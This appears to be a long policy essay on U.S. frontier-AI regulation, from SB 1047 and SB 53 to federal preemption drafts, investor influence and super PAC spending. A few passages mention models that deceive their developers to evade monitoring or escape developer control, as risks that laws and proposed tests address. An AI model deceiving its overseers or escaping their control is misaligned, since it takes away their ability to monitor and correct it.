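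OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. According to ThePrint, Meta said the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate instead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature. Some Democrats in Congress also objected. After the legislature softened the bill in August, a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

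Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several prominent academics supported the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Some opponents said the bill was a plot by the big AI companies to shut out competitors. Three of those companies openly opposed the bill, which is strong evidence against this claim, though Anthropic's position was more complicated.

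### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support the bill only if legislators made all of its proposed changes. The most important change would stop the state from suing a company over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted companies to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but to decide for themselves what it contained. If a catastrophe followed, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the company was liable. Anthropic also asked legislators to abolish a proposed new state agency, drop the checks on cloud customers and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

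Legislators accepted part of this. They removed the agency from the bill and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm, but kept the 72-hour deadline and the cloud checks. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The letter did not ask him to sign the bill.

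Later accounts simplify Anthropic's position on SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) says Anthropic cautiously supported the bill, while Astral Codex Ten says it came out in support. Both fairly summarize Anthropic's August letter, but the company never formally endorsed the bill, and in its July letter it refused to support the bill unless its conditions were met. A year later, when it endorsed Wiener's next bill, Anthropic wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier attempt.

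### The veto

According to Astral Codex Ten, the bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) said the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

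The objection about size is hard to take at face value because it applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. That law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The larger difference between the two bills is how much they require of those companies.

Astral Codex Ten suspects that Newsom vetoed the bill to repay donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This gives Newsom a motive but does not show that Conway changed his decision. Senior members of Newsom's own party and most of the industry had also publicly opposed the bill, so he had plenty of political reasons to veto it without a private favour.

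### What survived in three states

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of academics and other experts, whose June 2025 report recommended greater transparency. Wiener based SB 53 on that report. New York's RAISE Act became law that December, after changes that brought it close to SB 53, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares all four bills in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

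| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Required; the company decides what it says | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
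| Outside audits | Every year | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious risks | None | Yes |

Penalties also fell. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have cost a developer 10 per cent of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or $10 million if it spent $100 million. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face California's main duties.

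The safety groups did get some of their specialised worries addressed in state law, including provisions that other campaigners would probably not have thought to ask for. SB 53 treats a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, which SB 1047 had not listed separately. Companies must report a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally before any customer has access.

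But the legislature greatly weakened the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), an earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. Legislators removed the audits and cut the penalty to address opponents' concerns. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential, excluded contractors from whistleblower protection, barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. New York legislators also removed mandatory audits from an early version of the RAISE Act.

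This flexibility also lets a company comply without revealing much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which met California's requirements with a cursory, general framework. Bullock works at LawAI, a legal think tank, and otherwise approves of the law's light touch.

### How much Anthropic got

SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. Companies decide what their frameworks contain, have 15 days to report most incidents, and can redact what they publish if they keep the full version for five years. The law creates no new agency for frontier models, leaves out the checks on cloud customers, and excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Anthropic had asked for all of this. The main request missing from the law would have made it stricter by linking a company's liability for a catastrophe to the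 quality of its framework.

Anthropic's requests may not be why legislators removed the audits from SB 53, since other companies also wanted a lighter bill and the working group had recommended transparency. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, but the audits were already gone by then. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had argued for a stronger version and that they "were not the limiting factor", in a reply reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The Assembly committee's analysis partly supports him, since it attributes the cuts to the bill's opponents and lists Anthropic as a supporter, but it does not show what Anthropic asked for in private.

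SB 53 required fewer changes from Anthropic than it would have from a company with no safety framework. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that most leading developers already had one. A law that makes their existing practice a legal duty mostly affects competitors that do less. Still, if the leading companies had wanted to burden small rivals, they would have had little reason to welcome the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

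### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois made annual audits compulsory, which California and New York had declined to do. The timing probably helped. Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, and even the Trump administration briefly considered reviewing such models before release.

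The audits may be weaker than they sound. Bullock points out that the AI company chooses and pays its auditor, and that the law requires only "demonstrated competence" and audits that follow generally accepted standards. Hardly any such standards exist for catastrophic risks from AI. A strict auditor could also lose the client to a more lenient one. Bullock attributes the weakness to the state's limited capacity, not to poor drafting, and thinks a federal agency with the power to license auditors could do better.

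### Congress and the price of a federal law

A federal law could override, or preempt, all three state laws. Companies say they need one national standard instead of a patchwork, while many safety advocates fear that Congress will abolish the state rules and replace them with little. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, and CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes an essay in which Amodei argued against it. Congress dropped the freeze, but the White House has continued to campaign against state laws.

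In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Some of its text came almost word for word from SB 53, according to Bullock. The draft would have gone further than the states by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to license auditors and set minimum standards for audits. In return, it would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered subjects well beyond frontier safety, such as disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI.

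Bullock considered this the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because courts might read the ban on state laws too broadly. He thought replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal rules on the same subject would be a reasonable trade. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

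The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with lighter requirements for smaller developers. Trahan was one of five original cosponsors. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

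OpenAI and Anthropic also made their own proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan described preemption in much more detail than the methods for measuring risk or the bodies that would assess it. Anthropic made its proposal eight days after OpenAI's, calling for a testing regime modelled on aircraft regulation.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

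On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with several congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on civil rights or child safety.

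Some of the strongest criticism came from Anthropic's former allies. Encode had sponsored both California bills and was among the groups that supported SB 53 alongside Anthropic. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the main complaints. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require licences. The draft told the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin thought that this, along with the limits on state courts, could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

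Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that Anthropic had not yet worked out how to turn newer ideas, such as Amodei's on pacing AI development, into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the reply and disputes it point by point. Cimino said that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the government could abuse a power to halt models. Mowshowitz answered that some AI accidents could be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue the case afterwards. Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption section to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model.

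Cimino also defended the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion by pointing out that it came from California law. But in that law, SB 53, the figure mostly determines which risks a company has to write about, while in the draft it determines when the government can act. The threshold may be much too high for an emergency power, even if it makes sense for a reporting requirement. A model likely to kill 40 people would fall below it unless it also threatened $1 billion in damage.

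### Movement, companies or voters

The safety groups had more influence than their record of defeats suggests. SB 1047 failed, but it led to Newsom's working group, which led to SB 53, which supplied text for the first serious federal draft. CSIS also found that many of the same experts and organisations worked on both the state bills and the European code, and that some shared philanthropic funders. But the groups pursued their aims openly, and they lost on audits in both California and New York, on shutdown requirements in all three states, and on the size of the penalties. If the movement had controlled these legislatures, it would have kept at least one of these measures in California, where it started.

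Companies' interests better explain how strict the laws are. CSIS concluded that the most demanding versions failed, while those close to existing industry practice passed. But the industry was divided, with trade groups opposing even the weakened SB 53, which Anthropic supported. All three states passed laws, so any company that preferred no law at all did not get its way.

Public opinion probably explains why legislators kept trying. Astral Codex Ten reports that, in response to an opponents' poll with a heavily slanted question, supporters and opponents of SB 1047 agreed on neutral wording for a new poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent. But even a fair poll on an unfamiliar bill mostly measures whether people like the general idea. Few voters have a view on whether a company should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days, so a governor can satisfy most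 of them with a much weaker law, and lobbyists can concentrate on the details.

The main risk to the public now is that Congress will preempt the state laws with a bill like Anthropic's first draft, which would replace three sets of modest duties for the companies with one that only Congress could strengthen. People outside the industry would gain something the states could not give them if Congress instead replaced the state laws with licensed auditors and a capable federal agency.

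## Technology investors and the Trump administration

Technology investors are among the most determined supporters of a federal law to override state AI rules, and in 2025 some of them went to work in the White House. Critics say accelerationism captured federal AI policy through these investors. Much of the evidence resembles the evidence about effective altruism: a published philosophy, very rich donors and sympathetic people in government. But the investors got much more senior posts than the donor-funded fellows and had much more money at stake.

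### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) treats economic growth as the source of everything good. He says growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in developed countries and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. In his account, markets and technology form a machine that raises living standards as long as nobody stops it. He describes accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to keep the machine running.

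Andreessen calls deaths that faster AI development could have prevented, such as those from car crashes or pandemics, "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas includes existential risk, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle. He blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power. His recommended reading starts with the pseudonymous accounts of two founders of effective accelerationism.

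Andreessen's argument about deaths depends on probabilities that he does not give. If AI could save a million lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean a million preventable deaths. But if the delay also lowered the risk of AI killing everyone by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about eight million lives on average. Effective altruists make the same kind of calculation with different guesses.

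Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. If that held for AI, investors could get rich from it only by making everyone else much richer. But the figure is an average over past technologies, so it does not show that AI will be as harmless.

The manifesto proposes no AI laws and lists "regulatory capture" among its enemies. Readers can't tell from it whether federal law should override California's. The lobbying of Andreessen's firm is therefore the best guide to what investors wanted, but it is also where his beliefs are hardest to separate from his business.

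### From venture capital to the White House

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, co-founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024, arguing that Biden's policies threatened start-ups. In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, another venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). Sacks had held a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home (SFist, 2025). Later that month Trump named Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as senior policy adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, the firm's managing partner, went on to run the federal personnel office.

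Krishnan left the firm to take the job, but Sacks did not have to leave his because he joined as a special government employee, an unpaid temporary adviser who can keep working in the private sector. Federal law normally bars such advisers from working on matters that affect their own finances. An agency can waive the rule if it judges an adviser's interest too small to affect their work, and the White House gave Sacks two waivers in March 2025.

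Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that David Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. Sacks also sold shares in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Public's Radio, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI.

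The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the crypto waiver, which covers "particular matters of general applicability", the legal term for decisions that affect a whole industry rather than one named company. Sacks could therefore help write rules for crypto while he owned stakes in crypto companies. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee puts his remaining stakes in private crypto companies at under 3.8 per cent of his investments. For someone with $500 million invested, that could be as much as $19 million. Sacks's public filings do not give the value of what he kept.

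Kathleen Clark, a scholar of government ethics, told The Public's Radio that these were "sham ethics waivers". In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) asked Sacks how many days he had worked, since a special government employee may serve no more than 130 days in a year. That November the New York Times argued in an investigation that his policies had helped his friends and his own investments. Sacks's spokeswoman replied that the conflict-of-interest story was false, that he had followed the rules, and that the job had cost him money. Sacks said the newspaper had strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline.

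A waiver shows that the White House allowed a conflict of interest, so it does not clear Sacks of having one. But his critics have not shown that he changed any policy to benefit a particular holding. With stakes in hundreds of AI-linked companies, he would profit from nearly anything good for the industry, so his holdings do not reveal which decisions he would have made differently without them. Stigler's method has this flaw because it infers a policy's purpose from who gains.

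### The AI Action Plan

Sacks was one of three officials who signed the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, counted more than 90 federal actions in the plan and found that much of it echoed industry lobbyists. Andreessen Horowitz had sent the White House its own recommendations that March, so comparing its main requests with the plan is one way to check that finding.

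| What Andreessen Horowitz wanted | What the plan contains | Others who wanted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal law to override state rules on developing AI models | No override, but agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds | OpenAI, Google |
| Rules on harmful uses, not on developing models | A review of federal rules that hinder AI, with a view to repeal | Most of the industry |
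| Support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt | Support for open models | Meta, many academics |
| Computing power and data for start-ups and researchers | Support for a shared national research resource | Universities; a pilot began under Biden |
| Legal protection for training on copyrighted work | Nothing | OpenAI, Google |

Andreessen Horowitz got much of what it asked for, but so did many others. Dean Ball, who did much of the drafting, came from a think tank, not a venture firm. Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's AI order, seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him.

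The plan also includes several proposals that would count as enemy ideas under Andreessen's manifesto. It calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Effective altruists had wanted all three. The Brennan Center's description of the plan as sidestepping AI safety is therefore too strong, although the plan puts no duties on the companies that build the models.

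### State laws and chips

Only Congress could fully grant the investors' most important request. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill also failed. NOTUS attributes both failures to bipartisan opposition. Several Republican governors objected, as did populists in Trump's movement who distrust large technology companies.

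Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. He also asked Sacks and his science adviser to draft a law for Congress. The order could not repeal any state law, and it did not stop New York and Illinois from passing AI laws.

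Chip policy is harder to score because investors' interests differ. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, but they can help an investor in an American AI developer by denying chips to its Chinese rivals. Sacks argued for selling chips widely so that other countries would build on American technology, and in May 2025 the government dropped a Biden rule that would have capped exports to most of the world. In April it had stopped Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, but it reversed this decision in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip if the government got a quarter of the revenue. The Action Plan recommended stricter enforcement of chip controls, including checks on where the chips are, but policy has since both loosened and tightened.

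On other subjects, the administration ignored the free-market part of accelerationism. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. In September Trump put a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled workers, whom technology firms rely on heavily. Krishnan had argued for making skilled immigration easier, and some of Trump's supporters had attacked his appointment for that reason.

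### The 2026 midterms

Investors also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates. The network wants a single national regulatory framework that overrides state rules, a position Fortune (2025) described as aligned with Sacks's. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database run by the writer Molly White, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

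A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent organisation, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections. The restriction has limited effect, because a large gift for other work frees the group to spend other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's staff also gave about $3.2 million to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

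Both networks publicised fundraising totals that outsiders cannot fully check. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker built on federal filings, showed only $75.5 million for its main super PAC at the end of March. In June, Public First's parent organisation claimed $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Independent expenditures, the money super PACs spend directly for or against candidates, allow a fairer comparison. The Public First figures below combine its two spending arms, using Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*.

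| Independent expenditures, early December 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| On Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |
| On everyone else | $29.4 million | $11.3 million |
| Next largest sum | $5.2 million for Darline Graham | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee |

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so Leading the Future had not replaced Bores with an opponent of the law. Fortune (2026) concluded after the primary that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

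In the other races, Leading the Future spent more than two and a half times as much as Public First, mostly on safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Of those races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

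Stan reports that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. These losses are weak evidence about AI, since Republicans did badly across the country that night. The networks' wins are just as hard to interpret, as White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* using Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted crypto and AI money together and found that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning.

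A super PAC can also influence people it never spends money on. A state legislator who saw $8.2 million go into defeating Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. There is some evidence against this. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes a Utah Republican who won his race after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

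Voters may also not know where the money went. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, filed a complaint that alleges, but does not establish, that two arms of Leading the Future paid their suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spent it (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

### Accelerationists, investors and Republicans

The investors published their requests, funded a network to pursue them and took government jobs, so they clearly intended to influence policy. It is less clear that their motive was accelerationist, because an investor who wanted only to make money would also have asked Congress to override state laws. The two motives should lead to different positions where accelerationist principles, such as keeping the state out of business, conflicted with what the administration wanted. In those cases, notably Intel and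 the visa fee, the outcome went against those principles.

Federal policy moved in the direction the investors wanted, but the binding results were modest. The Action Plan is a set of instructions to agencies, Congress twice refused to block state AI laws, and three large states passed laws on frontier models. The main rule Trump removed was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order, which he had promised to cancel before the investors supported him.

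Other explanations are at least as strong here as they were for the effective altruists. Republicans disliked business regulation long before the manifestos about AI, and officials in both parties wanted to stay ahead of China. OpenAI and Google asked for much the same things. If the interests of security officials weaken the claim that RAND's donors shaped the Biden order, these facts also weaken the claim about Sacks. Sacks had much more authority than any fellow, which makes his influence more likely, but no published draft shows that he or Krishnan changed a clause of the plan. Researchers could learn more by comparing the final text with the public comments the White House received.

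Whether the public lost depends mainly on that reporting duty. No publicly known model was large enough to fall under it when Trump revoked the order, but by outside estimates xAI's Grok 3 passed the threshold a month later. Developers of the largest models therefore had no general legal duty to report their safety tests to the federal government just when the rule would have begun to matter. California's law filled part of the gap a year later, and several companies voluntarily let the government test their models in the meantime. The public's loss was fairly small, but it would have been much larger if the investors had got their freeze on state laws.

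### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Officials in the same administration also made accusations of capture. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his hopes and fears for AI. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

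Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic agreed with much of the Action Plan and had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department. He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its main duties. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He said the main disagreement with the White House was over the freeze on state laws.

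Sacks had a point about Anthropic's interests, since SB 53 suited the company. But he exaggerated its role in the states. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes and chatbots for children, and Anthropic cannot have been behind most of them.

The charge also combines two accusations. In Yandle's story the Baptists and the bootleggers were separate people, but critics of Anthropic cast the company as both a believer in AI risk and a business that profits from rules about it. Anthropic does have connections to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who has said that she does not identify with the term effective altruism. Her view of the label matters less than whether Anthropic asked for rules that would hurt the public, and Sacks did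 not name any such rule.

### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei said that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. He accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military.

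Neither limit is specific to effective altruism. Civil liberties groups had opposed mass surveillance for decades, and an international campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2013. OpenAI, whose president was funding Leading the Future, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The company said the deal included similar limits, though critics thought the contract restricted the military less.

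The Pentagon had a better argument that did not depend on the label. Its supporters say that Congress and the courts should set limits on the armed forces, because elected officials, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for how the military behaves. Anthropic could reply that a company may choose what it sells, and that the government could have bought from another supplier without punishing Anthropic.

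The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models could be a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute concerns a contract and a penalty, and it changed no standard or regulation, so it is not evidence that a movement captured any rule.

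### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and a former Uber executive, called effective altruism "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

Effective altruism is easy to attack. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 per cent of its members leaned left, and they were mostly white, male and young. But the immediate disagreement was over whether to slow AI down. Amodei and Altman had both given loud public warnings the week before, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. Altman is an odd example of an effective altruist, since several members of the OpenAI board that briefly dismissed him in 2023 had links to the movement. Labelling a slowdown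 as effective altruism let officials attack the idea without explaining why the head of OpenAI was worried too.

The label also fails to explain public opinion. About 10,000 people have taken the movement's best-known pledge, to give away a tenth of their income. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, which would be roughly 170 million adults. "At least a moderate risk" is vague, and people may not act on what they tell a pollster. Still, 80 per cent of adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

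Effective altruists may have helped spread the fear of extinction, since their donors funded some of the groups that publicised it. They had much less to do with local worries. Stan notes that in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People living nearby can object to the land, water and electricity that data centres use without having a theory about the far future.

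## The AI companies' own standards body, 2023 to 2026

While Congress and the White House argued over who should regulate frontier models, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began designing their own regulator, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would write standards for testing models and reporting accidents, and decide who is qualified to audit an AI company. One worry is industry capture, since the companies would have founded the body that writes the rules they follow. But the candidates for its senior posts reportedly include a former Trump adviser from venture capital and two prominent AI safety researchers, so either of the movements that critics accuse of capturing AI policy could also gain a say in how it is run.

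### The Frontier Model Forum

The same companies already had a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, five days after making voluntary safety promises at the White House, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members fund the Forum, which publishes reports on subjects such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and security flaws. The Forum and several philanthropic donors also set up a research fund of more than $10 million. One donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on existential risk and had invested in Anthropic.

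The companies and a donor from the AI safety world were therefore paying for the same research within months of the Forum's founding. This shows a shared interest, but not that anyone changed a rule. The Forum cannot make rules, and its members face no penalty for ignoring its reports. Lawfare notes that every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the Forum, and that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

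Voluntary practices can still influence later laws. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act copied the companies' internal systems almost intact. That seems too strong, because the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that American companies favoured, as unsuitable for the Act. But legislators with little expertise tend to start from what companies already do, as California's did with SB 53.

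### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be American and under federal oversight, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would come from industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market.

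The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and whether models deceive people or try to bypass their safeguards. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

These are recognisably the AI safety movement's concerns, and *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, which makes a similar proposal, also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. But the companies had a more immediate reason to want a regulator. In June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a new model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. Claims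 Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's plan. Those three agree on little else, but a predictable 30-day review would suit any company that had just seen the government block a competitor's product.

### The Treasury plan and the draft order

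The Trump administration was considering a similar plan. According to Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and by mid-July Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Its supporters hoped to satisfy banks worried about AI-assisted hacking as well as AI companies that wanted consistent treatment. They had not settled who would pay or what the tests would be. Gadinis later described the body as reporting to a Treasury official, so either the plan changed or the accounts conflict.

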